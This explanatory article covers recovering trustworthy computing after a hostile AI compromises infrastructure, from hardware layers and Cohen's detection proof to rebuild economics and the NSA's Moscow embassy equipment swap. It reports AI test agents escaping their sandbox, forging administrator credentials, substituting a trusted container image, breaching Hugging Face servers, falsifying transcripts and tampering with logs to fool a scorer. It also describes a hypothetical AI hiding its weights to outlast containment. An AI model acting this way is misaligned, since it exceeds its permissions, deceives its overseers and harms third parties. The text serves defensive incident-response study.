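# Restoring trustworthy computing after a hostile AI has compromised the infrastructure

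## What a trusted computer is, and what a hostile AI can do to one

Restoring trustworthy computing after a compromise means obtaining computers that people have good reason to rely on, even though an intruder has controlled the networks, build servers or suppliers that would normally provide them. Companies already recover from smaller break-ins by wiping the affected machines and reinstalling software from a vendor they have no reason to doubt. Recovery is harder when the vendor, the installer and the machine running the installer are suspect too. An artificial intelligence (AI) system with strong hacking skills could cause this, whether it had escaped its operators' control or was working for people who meant harm. Nobody has yet carried out a recovery on that scale, so the evidence comes from smaller break-ins, espionage cases, laboratory attacks and prototypes.

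In computer security, a component is trusted if the security of the system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. It is trustworthy if somebody has evidence that it behaves correctly. Most computers have many trusted components, and only a few of them are trustworthy.

### The layers of a computer

Engineers describe a computer as a stack of layers, each running on the one below. The processor, memory and other chips form the bottom layer. Firmware, the next layer, is software stored in a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. On most personal computers, the main firmware follows a standard called UEFI, the successor to BIOS. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, runs above the firmware and shares memory, files and devices among programs. The applications people use form the top layer.

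Suppose someone types a password into a web browser. A small processor in the keyboard, running its own firmware, turns each key press into a number and sends it to the computer. The operating system converts the number to a character and passes it to the browser, which encrypts the password and sends it to a website.

A tampered browser can keep a copy of a password typed into it. A tampered operating system can steal the password even if the browser is unaltered, because every character passes through the operating system first. It can also hide the theft, because a security program that checks files for changes gets their contents from the operating system, which can supply the original version. Altered firmware, which starts the operating system, can change the operating system in memory after loading it, so an examiner who takes out the disk and reads it on another machine finds nothing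 wrong. The processor carries out every instruction, including those of any checking program. A processor with an added circuit could grant full privileges whenever it processed a particular sequence of data, and software on that machine would have no second source to compare the result against.

*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, states the same rule from the defender's side: a boundary between programs protects only those who control the layer beneath it. Attached equipment can also reach that lower layer. A remote KVM (keyboard, video, mouse) lets an administrator operate a computer over the network, down to the BIOS settings. In November 2026 the manufacturer GL.iNet found that an attacker had put malicious software on some of its routers and KVMs, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) concluded that a compromised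 KVM is in effect a compromised computer. GL.iNet was still investigating whether the intruder had touched the computers connected to the devices.

The trusted computing base of a system is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. For a password typed into a browser, it includes the keyboard's firmware, the UEFI code, the operating system with its drivers, the browser, and the chips beneath them. Together these contain tens of millions of lines of code, plus circuitry that almost nobody outside the manufacturers has seen. The Orange Book, the American Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s, formalised the term. According to Unmitigated Risk, its central observation was that a small base is easier to make trustworthy. But an attacker who swaps even a tiny signing program for a lookalike gains all the access the original had,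 so defenders also need proof of which program is running.

Much of that proof relies on two mathematical tools. The first is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. For a sound 256-bit function, the best known way to find a second file that matches a given hash is trial and error, which would take about 2^256 attempts. A person who wrote down a program's hash before an attack can therefore check years later whether a copy is the same program. A match doesn't show that the original was safe, and the check is reliable only if the machine computing the hash is trustworthy.

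A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. The maker uses the key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the file. Anyone who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass the same check. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing (models given tools and left to work through tasks on their own) recovered the key that an internal software server used to sign its administrator passes. The server accepted the passes they forged, according to the company's technical report.

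An implant is code or circuitry placed in a system so that an intruder keeps access or control. The agents in that case didn't need one, because they could create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. Defenders looking only for planted code would have missed their way in.

### Three levels of compromise

How much defenders must rebuild depends on how far down the intruder got, and on whether the damage reaches their suppliers.

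| Level | What the intruder controls | What the intruder needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating systems, applications and accounts | A stolen password or key, or a flaw in software that the intruder can reach |
| 2 | All of level 1, and also firmware, build systems and shared software sources | Administrator rights and a way to write to firmware chips, or control of a server from which other machines take their software |
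| 3 | All of level 2, and also chip designs, factories and manufacturers' signing keys | Access to a manufacturer's design files, production line or key store; for an altered chip, also the months that production takes |

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was essentially a level 1 compromise. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write a working attack on a known software flaw. They broke out of their isolated environment through the server that supplied their software packages. They then found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had left exposed on the internet, and uploaded datasets designed to make the company's processing servers disclose files and then run commands. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 production servers and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster. One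 agent altered a private source repository and triggered its automated build, a step towards level 2, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face could recover by rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials.

In the established firmware cases at level 2, the attackers were human. MITRE ATT&CK's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists UEFI implants including LoJax and one that the company Hacking Team developed to keep its remote-access software on targeted machines. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove such an implant, because it is in the firmware, below the operating system.

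However, AI agents have tampered with a shared software source. Starting on July 9, an agent at OpenAI exploited a previously unknown flaw in the internal package server to make it store a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run) that the agent chose under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution and found no evidence that any machine had fetched the substitute. The agent was trying to get an easier target for its own test, but the same substitution by an intruder with larger aims would have spread an implant through a channel that every machine relied on.

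There is little evidence for level 3. In August 2026 Jacob Baines of the security firm VulnCheck reported that routers from the Chinese maker Zbtlink had shipped from the factory with a backdoor that allowed remote commands with full privileges. The company denied it but halted downloads of its firmware, according to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*. The allegation concerns software, and nobody has claimed that an AI was involved. A stolen firmware-signing key would do more harm than one bad product line, because every device that relied on the key would accept the thief's updates as genuine.

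### What changes when the intruder is an AI

Human teams write implants slowly and reuse them, so defenders who find one copy can search for it elsewhere. An AI able to write a different implant for each model of machine would remove that advantage. The July incident showed agents doing the parallel work this would require, though it showed no such implants. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board on the package server. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, often specialising in one part of it. On July 19 agents also adapted a published attack on the Linux operating system until it worked on the machine they were running on. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*,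 a comment on a laboratory worm that ran with no human in the loop, advises against assuming that attackers' methods will stay stable, although even that worm took time to carry out its attack.

The agents also moved quickly. OpenAI estimates that they went from running code in one container to administrative access across several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. The compromise of OpenAI's own package server matters more for recovery. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after finding that agents had gained administrator control, and switched to a fresh copy the next day. Within three days, agents in a new round of tests had built another message board and reached the internet through a different flaw. The new server was clean but had the same weaknesses as the original, and the agents could find them about as quickly as OpenAI could reinstall it.

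An AI may also know how defenders work, because guides to incident response are public and a model can learn them in training. At OpenAI the agents read the published paper on ExploitGym, concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts, and began falsifying the record to satisfy it. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all of them small trials. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the episode is stronger evidence that the agents tried to deceive defenders than that they understood them. The agents had also got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, where an intruder could read a recovery plan while the staff were still discussing it.

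The last difference is that a hostile AI may have compromised the tools defenders need for repair. Defenders download clean software from package servers, and the agents controlled one. Defenders also build programs with compilers, which translate source code into machine code, and Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can plant a backdoor in what it builds. Increasingly, defenders also use AI to investigate. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and never caught it lying, but wrote that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

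No known public account describes an AI placing an implant in firmware or in a chip. OpenAI's agents held full administrator rights on several machines, which is the usual starting point for a firmware attack, but the company's description of what they did next is about accounts, server plug-ins, containers and keys. This is only moderately reassuring, because the agents had no need to attack firmware, and firmware implants are so hard to detect that a successful one might go unreported for a long time.

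AI systems have already helped find flaws that an attacker could use to install an implant. Google and Anthropic say that their models independently found an 18-year-old UEFI flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Attackers can use the flaw to bypass Secure Boot, which stops firmware from starting software without an approved signature. The researcher Quentin Kaiser used AI to help uncover a flaw in old Broadcom Wi-Fi software that lets a nearby attacker run code on a router without its password. He roughly estimates that it affects 1.5 million devices in Belgium alone, according to Cybernews' *Secret Broadcom chip flaw lets nearby hackers take over millions of routers*. Finding such flaws used to take scarce experts and is getting easier, but an implant would still require code that fits the particular device and survives its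 updates.

The evidence also has a gap on motive. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. No AI in these cases is known to have tried to keep infrastructure from its owners' control or to sabotage a recovery. OpenAI could end its incident by shutting down models that ran on its own computers.

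### The starting assumption

Recovery from a hostile AI has to start from a worse position than OpenAI's. This section assumes that people have cut the AI off from enough places for work to begin, but that copies of it, or implants it left behind, may remain active elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. He argues that recovery can begin after containment alone, though with more difficulty. In his hypothetical example of what might survive, an AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among many household devices and leaves a small program to follow the news and reassemble it once the emergency measures end. He thinks replacing the network and computing equipment would give "nearly complete confidence" that the threat was gone,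 but he expects societies to refuse the cost in all but the most extreme cases.

There is more evidence for the parts of that scenario than for the whole. Symantec caught a human-built attack agent that takes over exposed AI systems, runs at its victims' expense and is allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* adds that the number of successful takeovers is unknown. Cybernews' *Hackers infect GL.iNet routers and KVMs with malware* reported that GL.iNet closed the route into its routers on the day it discovered the attack, but the malicious software already on them remained. At OpenAI, the agents that forged administrator passes on July 19 had found key material and forging code left by earlier agents, which came from a different model and a different test. Defenders therefore have to keep their clean environment,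 the set of rebuilt machines, separate from everything still suspect and treat anything that enters it as a possible source of reinfection.

Recovery runs roughly from the bottom of the stack upwards. Defenders first decide what to clean, rebuild or replace, and which computing functions people need soonest. They then look for software and equipment whose integrity is supported by evidence from before the attack, and for hardware simple enough to inspect. They use these to rebuild firmware, the checks that run at start-up, compilers and operating systems. They wait until this is done before they let in outside software and old data, issue new keys, and decide which machine-learning models they can use again.

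## Why searching for implants cannot show that a system is clean

After a break-in, investigators usually look for what the intruder left behind by scanning disks for known malicious files, checking logs for unexpected connections and listing running programs. A confirmed implant proves that the system is compromised. But these methods can miss implants, so even repeated searches that find nothing do not prove that the system is clean.

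After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face reported that no unauthorised change to its software had reached customers and that its network records showed no large removal of data. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such statements "bounded findings", because data can leave a network without appearing in the logs that somebody reviewed. Such a finding may be enough for a company deciding what to tell its customers, but it is a poor basis for a clean environment, where one missed implant could reinfect every machine that defenders have rebuilt.

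### Cohen's proof

Better scanners miss fewer implants, but no scanner can be right about every program. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen showed why in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), with the argument given below. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), he defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program as input, always finishes, and returns "true" if the program is a virus and "false" if it is not.
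2. An attacker writes a program called CV that contains a copy of D.
3. When CV runs, it first applies D to its own code. If D returns "false", CV infects another program. If D returns "true", CV infects nothing.
4. If D returns "true" for CV, then CV never infects anything. It is not a virus, and D is wrong.
5. If D returns "false" for CV, then CV infects other programs. It is a virus, and D is wrong again.
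6. D must return one of the two answers, and both are wrong, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. The result also applies to implants that never copy themselves. If CV sends the administrator's password to an intruder in step 3 instead of infecting a program, the same argument rules out a perfect detector of password theft.

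Watching a program run has the same problem. Cohen's example is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which counts as a virus under his definition even though it is doing its job. It does this only on particular inputs, so an observer would have to recognise those inputs beforehand, which is the original problem again. An implant that waits for a certain date or message is just as hard to catch, because a month of normal behaviour does not show what the program will do later.

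3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) covers Cohen's theorem and a later result, which shows that some viruses that rewrite themselves as they spread are undetectable. A defender can write a test for any one copy of such a virus, but no program can recognise all the copies without error.

### What the proof leaves open

Cohen ruled out a detector that is never wrong, but one that makes mistakes can still be useful. A scanner that rejects every program it has not seen before will catch all new viruses, but it will also reject a lot of good software. Detecting one known virus is easy. Cohen's sample virus began with the line 1234567, and a program that refused to run any file starting with that line would stop it. He pointed out, however, that an attacker who knew about the check could change the line to 123456. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017)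 argues that defenders should accept the theorem and aim for methods that work well in practice. This is sensible advice against ordinary malicious software, because attackers reuse most of it, but it helps less against an adversary that studies the method and writes something new.

The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all to see whether a program ever misbehaves. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far too many for any computer to check. In practice, this exception helps only with very small systems and with programs that engineers have designed to keep proofs about them manageable.

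Comparison with a known-good copy is much more useful than searching for implants. A known-good copy is software, data or equipment whose integrity rests on evidence from before the attack or from independent reconstruction. A computer can always determine whether two files contain the same bits, without having to predict what the program might do when it runs. Hugging Face used this method on the software it publishes, and its container images and packages matched their expected hashes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

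Comparing files against expected hashes works only if the list of hashes is accurate, so the list must come from a place the intruder could not write to. Many things on a working computer, such as databases, logs and settings that staff change every week, also have no fixed correct content to compare against. Where a complete known-good copy exists, installing it is often no harder than checking against it, and removes the risk of overlooking a difference.

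### What a failed search is worth

A search can still make an implant less likely, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a machine contains an implant, and let m be the miss rate, the share of implants that the search fails to find. If clean machines never cause false alarms, the probability that an implant remains after the search finds nothing is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

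If half of 1,000 machines contain an implant and a search misses one implant in five, the search finds 400 implants and misses 100. The 500 clean machines also produce no finding, so 100 of the 600 machines that appear clean still contain an implant. That is about 17 per cent, which is what the formula gives for p = 0.5 and m = 0.2.

If only 5 per cent of the machines had an implant at the start, each machine that appeared clean after the same search would still have about a 1 per cent chance of having one. That risk might be acceptable for one computer, but a recovery needs many. If 1,000 machines each have an independent 1 per cent chance of having an implant, the probability that all of them are clean is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent, and on average ten would have an implant. For a 95 per cent chance that all 1,000 are clean, each machine's chance of having an implant would have to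 fall to about 1 in 20,000. If 5 per cent had implants at the start, the search could miss no more than about one implant in 1,000.

Nobody can measure the miss rate for implants that nobody has found. Companies that make scanners test them on known malicious software, but those tests are weak evidence of how well the scanners find software an adversary has written itself. The Hugging Face investigation produced one real miss rate, though for stolen credentials in logs and not for implants. The agents had cut the stolen material into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only 25 per cent of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest, and so learned how much the scan had missed, only because they reproduced the key and could decode the material. If a search for implants had the same miss rate (m = 0.75) and the chance of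 an implant was 50 per cent beforehand, finding nothing would still leave a 43 per cent chance that one was there.

### Why the same implant escapes every search

Repeated searches help if their misses are independent. Three such searches that each miss 20 per cent of implants would together miss 0.8 per cent, and the 17 per cent in the example would also fall to about 0.8 per cent. If all three miss the same implants, the figure stays at 17 per cent.

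A capable adversary can make several scanners miss the same implant. It can obtain the scanners that defenders use and change its implant until none of them reports it. Many scanners look for the same known files and suspicious behaviour, so an implant built to avoid one may well avoid several. The July agents put similar effort into defeating a check. METR and Redwood Research, which independently investigated the incident, found that the agents had a universal way to cheat on their test within four hours. The agents then spent days working together to try to make the scorer accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

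The result is different if infections are correlated across machines. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 machines have the same hidden implant, and that otherwise none does. The probability that all are clean is then 99 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if each machine has an independent 1 per cent risk. In the bad case, though, the machines that defenders use to check the others also have the implant, so defenders have nothing clean to start from. A real attack would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and defenders cannot calculate where without knowing how the adversary works.

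A tampered operating system can hide its own changes from a scanner running on the same machine. The miss rate for that implant is then close to 1, and the formula gives roughly p, the probability that the defenders started with. Reading the disk on a known-good computer avoids relying on the suspect operating system, but the disk's own firmware still supplies the data.

Logs have a similar weakness if the intruder could write to them. Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, relied heavily on logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they had taken over as a base. The investigators matched these with records from Hugging Face's own platform, which makes the timeline more credible, but only for actions that left a trace in the recovered logs. An intruder that deleted its logs, or filled them with invented actions,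 could have sent the investigators to the wrong machines.

### How Hugging Face recovered

The July incident is the best-documented recovery from an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took from July 9 to July 13 and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), but investigators still had to work out which ones had succeeded. There were too many to read by hand, so they used AI models.

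Hugging Face's investigators first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it involved submitting real attack code, and the safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anybody can download and run it) from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The company has not published an error rate for that analysis.

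Hugging Face staff shut down the dataset service the agents had used to get in and cut off the agents' access to the internal network. They fixed both flaws in the service, replaced passwords, tokens and encryption keys, and then wiped and rebuilt part of the core infrastructure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. They also inspected every source repository the agents' stolen tokens could reach. By July 16, three days after the last recorded action, the company had rebuilt the servers it knew to be compromised and had started replacing other credentials as a precaution.

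Deleting the agents' programs one at a time would have been unreliable, because on 11 servers the agents had set up workloads that could return after somebody deleted individual copies. Cohen described the same difficulty in 1984. A disinfected program can become infected again if the system keeps running during the clean-up, so he thought removal would probably be impossible without some interruption of service.

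The investigators also had trouble recognising what they found. The agents had scattered files from their hacking test across the infrastructure, and these closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence from the operating system's own tools. A suspicious file proved compromise only if the team could confirm what it was, and often it could not. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt any system where there was doubt. The team rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure, all of it from clean images (stored copies of a server's complete software). Some of those servers may have contained nothing worse than test files, but the extra work of rebuilding them meant that the team did not have to determine which ones.

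The *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists what worked: replacing credentials in bulk, reconstructing the timeline with AI, and immutable infrastructure, in which staff never modify a running server but replace it with a fresh one built from an image. In the announcement of the report, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing steps that the attacking AI may have hallucinated. It also tells organisations to practise rapid recovery within the month and to keep an open-weight model already tested on malicious code. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the report, wrote for the training organisation SANS that investigators now face an attacker that unintentionally fabricates evidence in volume. The guidance came out two weeks after the attack and rests mainly on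 one incident, but its preference for rebuilding is sound because it also follows from the limits of searching.

### Why the case is weak evidence for a hostile AI

The agents were not trying to keep hidden control of Hugging Face. The company believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, while METR and Redwood Research put more weight on the agents' efforts to fool the scorer. Neither purpose required an implant that would survive for months. The agents kept their access for a few days by using self-restoring workloads and registering devices on the company's private network 181 times, and both methods were fairly conspicuous.

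The agents were also careless in ways that helped the investigators. They often left behind the keys they had used to encrypt files, and they filled activity logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. But they were cautious about damage. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service was a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. An AI that meant to stay in the system would have reason to do far less and to remove its keys, and it might damage backups on purpose.

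Hugging Face also got help from the attacking side. OpenAI contacted the company on July 20 about credentials that OpenAI's investigation had uncovered, and later contributed to the published timeline. Defenders would have no such source if nobody controlled the AI. The clean images were available because, as far as the company could tell, the agents had not altered the software supply that produced them. The recovery is good evidence that a prepared company can rebuild quickly after a level 1 compromise, but it gives almost no information about finding a patient intruder or rebuilding when the images themselves are suspect.

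### Choosing to clean, rebuild or replace

Defenders can clean, rebuild or replace a suspect machine. Cleaning removes the implants they have found and keeps everything else. Rebuilding erases the machine's software and installs known-good copies on the same hardware. Replacing means using different hardware.

Defenders can precisely remove only what they can precisely identify. Cohen suggested a cruder method, deleting every file written after the virus arrived. This requires knowing when the virus arrived, but defenders know only the date of the earliest sign they have found. Hugging Face's timeline of the July attack begins on July 9. OpenAI later reported that other agents had used exposed access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face on May 26. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but an investigation confined to July would have missed it.

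| Level of compromise | Usual choice | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1: operating systems, applications and accounts | Rebuild from known-good copies and issue new credentials | Clean a machine if a missed implant would do little harm and the machine stays outside the clean environment |
| 2: also firmware, build systems and shared software sources | Rebuild the firmware and build systems as well, using tools from outside the compromised network | Replace any device whose firmware defenders cannot rewrite and check independently |
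| 3: also chip designs, factories and manufacturers' signing keys | Replace with equipment that the intruder had no opportunity to alter | Keep suspect equipment for isolated work in which a wrong result or a leak would do little harm |

Defenders should choose the rebuild level based on what the intruder had the access and time to do, because choosing it based on what they have found would mean relying on a failed search again. An intruder with administrator rights on a physical server may have been able to write an implant to its firmware, where it would survive a rebuild of the operating system. Administrator rights on a rented virtual server do not normally give access to the physical machine's firmware, so a level 1 rebuild is easier to justify there. Defenders can also rule out tampering by the AI with any chip that left the factory before the AI existed, and they can establish this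 from a delivery record without searching the chip.

A rebuild also fails if the new machine has a way in, as OpenAI's replacement package server did.

The main objection to the rule is the cost of rebuilding. Let q be the chance that an implant remains after cleaning, L the loss it would cause, and C the extra cost of rebuilding. If rebuilding removes the implant, it is worthwhile when qL is greater than C. When q is 17 per cent, as in the earlier example, the loss must be more than six times the extra cost. When q is 1 per cent, it must be more than 100 times the extra cost. An isolated computer that displays a lunch menu may not meet either condition. A server that issues passwords for a hospital almost certainly meets both, because the loss includes every machine that an intruder could reach from it.

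The objection is strongest where rebuilding stops something that people need. Hugging Face could create new servers from stored images with little manual work, but a factory controller installed 20 years ago may have no stored image, and its supplier may have closed. Taking it offline can cost more than the equipment is worth, or endanger people. Cohen's work suggests a partial answer: isolate one group of users and cure their machines while the others continue to work. The groups must stay separated, because any connection to the uncured machines can carry the infection back. This also prevents them from freely sharing software or data until the work is finished.

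Replacing equipment is harder to justify on these terms, because new equipment is expensive and, in a level 3 compromise, a new device from the same manufacturer may be no safer than the old one. In 1984 the United States replaced all the electronic equipment in a single building, its embassy in Moscow. To do the same for a whole country, defenders would have to spread the work over years and start with the machines that the others depend on.

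## Replacing all equipment at the American embassy in Moscow

The embassy operation, called Project Gunman, shows what it takes to replace nearly all the electronics in a building while the adversary is watching it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's own, ran the project. Maneki's *Learning from the Enemy* (2012), an official NSA history, draws on internal reports and interviews with participants, so it is well informed but gives mainly the agency's side.

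### The warning and the plan

In January 1983 the French embassy in Moscow told Paris that it had found bugs in all its teleprinters, which sent and received typed messages. It had installed the teleprinters more than five years earlier, according to documents obtained by a French magazine and described in *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say* (Dobbs, 1985). Maneki writes that the NSA learned in August 1983 of an implant at a friendly country's embassy, but does not name the country. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* identifies it as France, which fits the dates.

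NSA analysts examined the foreign implant and concluded that only a large, modern industry could have made its parts, so the Soviet Union had probably made more. They also judged that all but the best-trained technicians would miss it even if they took the equipment apart. The NSA therefore decided to remove the American embassy's equipment and search it in the United States. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984, and Walter Deeley, who ran the NSA's communications security, gave his staff 100 days to replace everything.

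The embassy had no central list of its equipment, and the diagrams the NSA obtained often did not match the machines suppliers had delivered. Departments also ran their own versions of software on their Wang office computers, so technicians could not simply swap one computer for another. An open inventory might have alerted the Soviets, so the NSA sent telecommunications staff to gather the details quietly.

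About 60 per cent of the replacements came from the NSA and other existing sources, and the agency bought the rest. It fell short only on typewriters. The embassy needed 250 IBM Selectrics that would run on Soviet mains power, but IBM's factory in Kentucky had little stock left and European sources had none. The NSA got 50 and put them in the most sensitive offices.

### Custody from the workshop to the desk

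Chain of custody means keeping continuous, recorded control of an item from a point where people have reason to trust it until it reaches its user. This is meant to make tampering impossible or visible. The NSA began by testing, X-raying and dismantling each replacement machine in trailers on its own grounds. Staff recorded anything unusual so they could compare the machine with its original state when it came back for periodic examination.

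They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce. Burlap around the crates marked them as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs could not inspect. The staples in the burlap had microscopic markings. Light sensors in the shipping trailers recorded the dates when anyone opened the doors.

The shipment left in May 1984. Three hours before the flight, the crane at Dover Air Force Base was out of order, so the NSA rented another to load the plane because it did not want to store the equipment there. Two couriers with security clearances accompanied the cargo to Frankfurt, where American personnel guarded it in a warehouse until it could be flown to Moscow in stages. At the embassy, an NSA employee installed alarms in the attic storeroom and wired them to the Marine guards' post. The team carried each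 new machine to its desk, took the old one up to the attic and packed it in the new machine's box. The Soviets had switched off the lift after the first day, so most of the equipment, roughly 10 tons going in and 11 tons coming out, had to be carried by hand.

The NSA also needed a cover story, because it feared interference and because the Soviets had a history of poisoning or injuring technicians who looked for bugs. Large deliveries were normal in spring, since the embassy's outdoor hoist froze every winter. The ambassador learned of the project from a handwritten note and told his staff that they were getting an upgrade. Maneki writes that, as far as the NSA knows, the Soviets did not interfere with any of the shipments. The absence of detected tampering is fairly good evidence that none occurred, because staff compared the seals and machines with records they had made themselves.

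### The implant in the typewriters

About 25 people searched the returned equipment at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters, comparing X-rays of each item with reference images. They started with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside a metal bar that ran along its length. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether the circuits were a bug, because some typewriters had electronic memory. The technician later said he had been lucky and could easily have missed the coil after looking at so many X-rays.

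A Selectric types with a metal ball that has the characters on its surface. Six small arms control how far the ball turns and tilts, so each character corresponds to a pattern of arms that move or stay still. The Soviet implant read that pattern in four steps:

1. Soviet technicians replaced the six arms with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip.
2. Six magnetic sensors, hidden in a hollowed-out copy of the support bar, detected which arms had moved.
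3. The circuit compressed the result into a four-bit code and stored up to eight of these codes.
4. When the store was full, a transmitter sent the codes by radio to a nearby listening post in one very short burst.

The implant could not detect spaces, backspaces or hyphens. Four bits also give only 16 codes, fewer than the number of characters on the ball, so some characters must have shared a code. NSA analysts worked out that the Soviets could probably recover the text from the likelihood of different letter combinations.

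The first of these typewriters reached Moscow in 1976, and inspectors missed the implants for about eight years. Much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect the implants' short bursts. The Soviets transmitted in the same bands as their television stations, which masked the signal, and could switch the implants off by remote control when inspectors were nearby. Inspectors also used a detector that finds hidden electronics by their radio harmonics. The implants had a filter to suppress these harmonics, so their designers evidently knew the inspectors' methods.

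Inspectors also missed clues. In 1978 they found an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. A technician examined typewriters that year but X-rayed only the motor and power parts, because he assumed that a bug would draw mains electricity. Maneki explains that the implants then ran on batteries, although her dates show that one typewriter with a mains-powered implant had gone to Moscow in November 1977. The embassy destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not establish who had used the bugged machines.

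The NSA found implants in 6 of the 44 typewriters that came back. It then trained inspectors from other agencies, who found seven more in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate, for a total of 16. The swap had removed only six of the embassy's 13 known implants. Four of those 13 had been shipped in January 1984, five months after the NSA learned of the foreign implant.

### The building that Americans could not clean

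Soviet intelligence officers most likely altered the typewriters while Soviet customs held them, and nobody has suggested that IBM's factory was involved. The NSA could therefore solve the problem by buying replacements from IBM and guarding the delivery. That remedy was not available for the new office building the Americans were constructing behind the old embassy, because the Soviet Union had supplied the structure itself.

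Under terms agreed in 1972, Soviet workers built the foundations and frame from Soviet materials, including concrete columns and beams cast off-site. The contract allowed the State Department only nine supervisors, and sometimes as few as five were there. Victor Sheymov, a defector from the KGB (the Soviet security service), said he had warned American officials in 1980 that the KGB would put listening devices in the concrete and steel. The work continued until August 1985. In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, blames the State Department's neglect of security and the intelligence agencies' confidence that they could find and disarm any bug.

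James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who led a review of the unfinished US embassy building in Moscow, reported in 1987 that the investigators did "not yet understand either the technology or the underlying strategy". The devices were often inside structural parts, and engineers worried that removing them for study had weakened the building. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, described a building about 65 per cent complete and "permeated" with devices. Officials and legislators argued for years over what to do with it. Hyde's *Embassy Moscow* (1990), the second part of his account, sets out most of the choices and their estimated costs.

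| Option | Estimate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Find the devices and neutralise them | None given | Investigators did not understand the devices, and the search was damaging the structure |
| Replace the top three or five of the eight floors | $202 million or $225 million | Devices would remain in the floors below |
| Finish the building for unclassified work and add a secure annex | $320–350 million | The annex might need more Soviet land and years of negotiation |
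| Demolish everything above the foundation and rebuild | $270 million | High cost, and the old foundation might hold devices |

Hyde favoured demolishing the embassy and rebuilding it. He argued that staff could not keep every sensitive remark inside a few secure rooms, and that even unclassified gossip helped the KGB choose whom to recruit. He conceded that nobody could be certain a rebuilt embassy was free of bugs, but argued that it would have fewer of them and that new ones would be riskier to plant.

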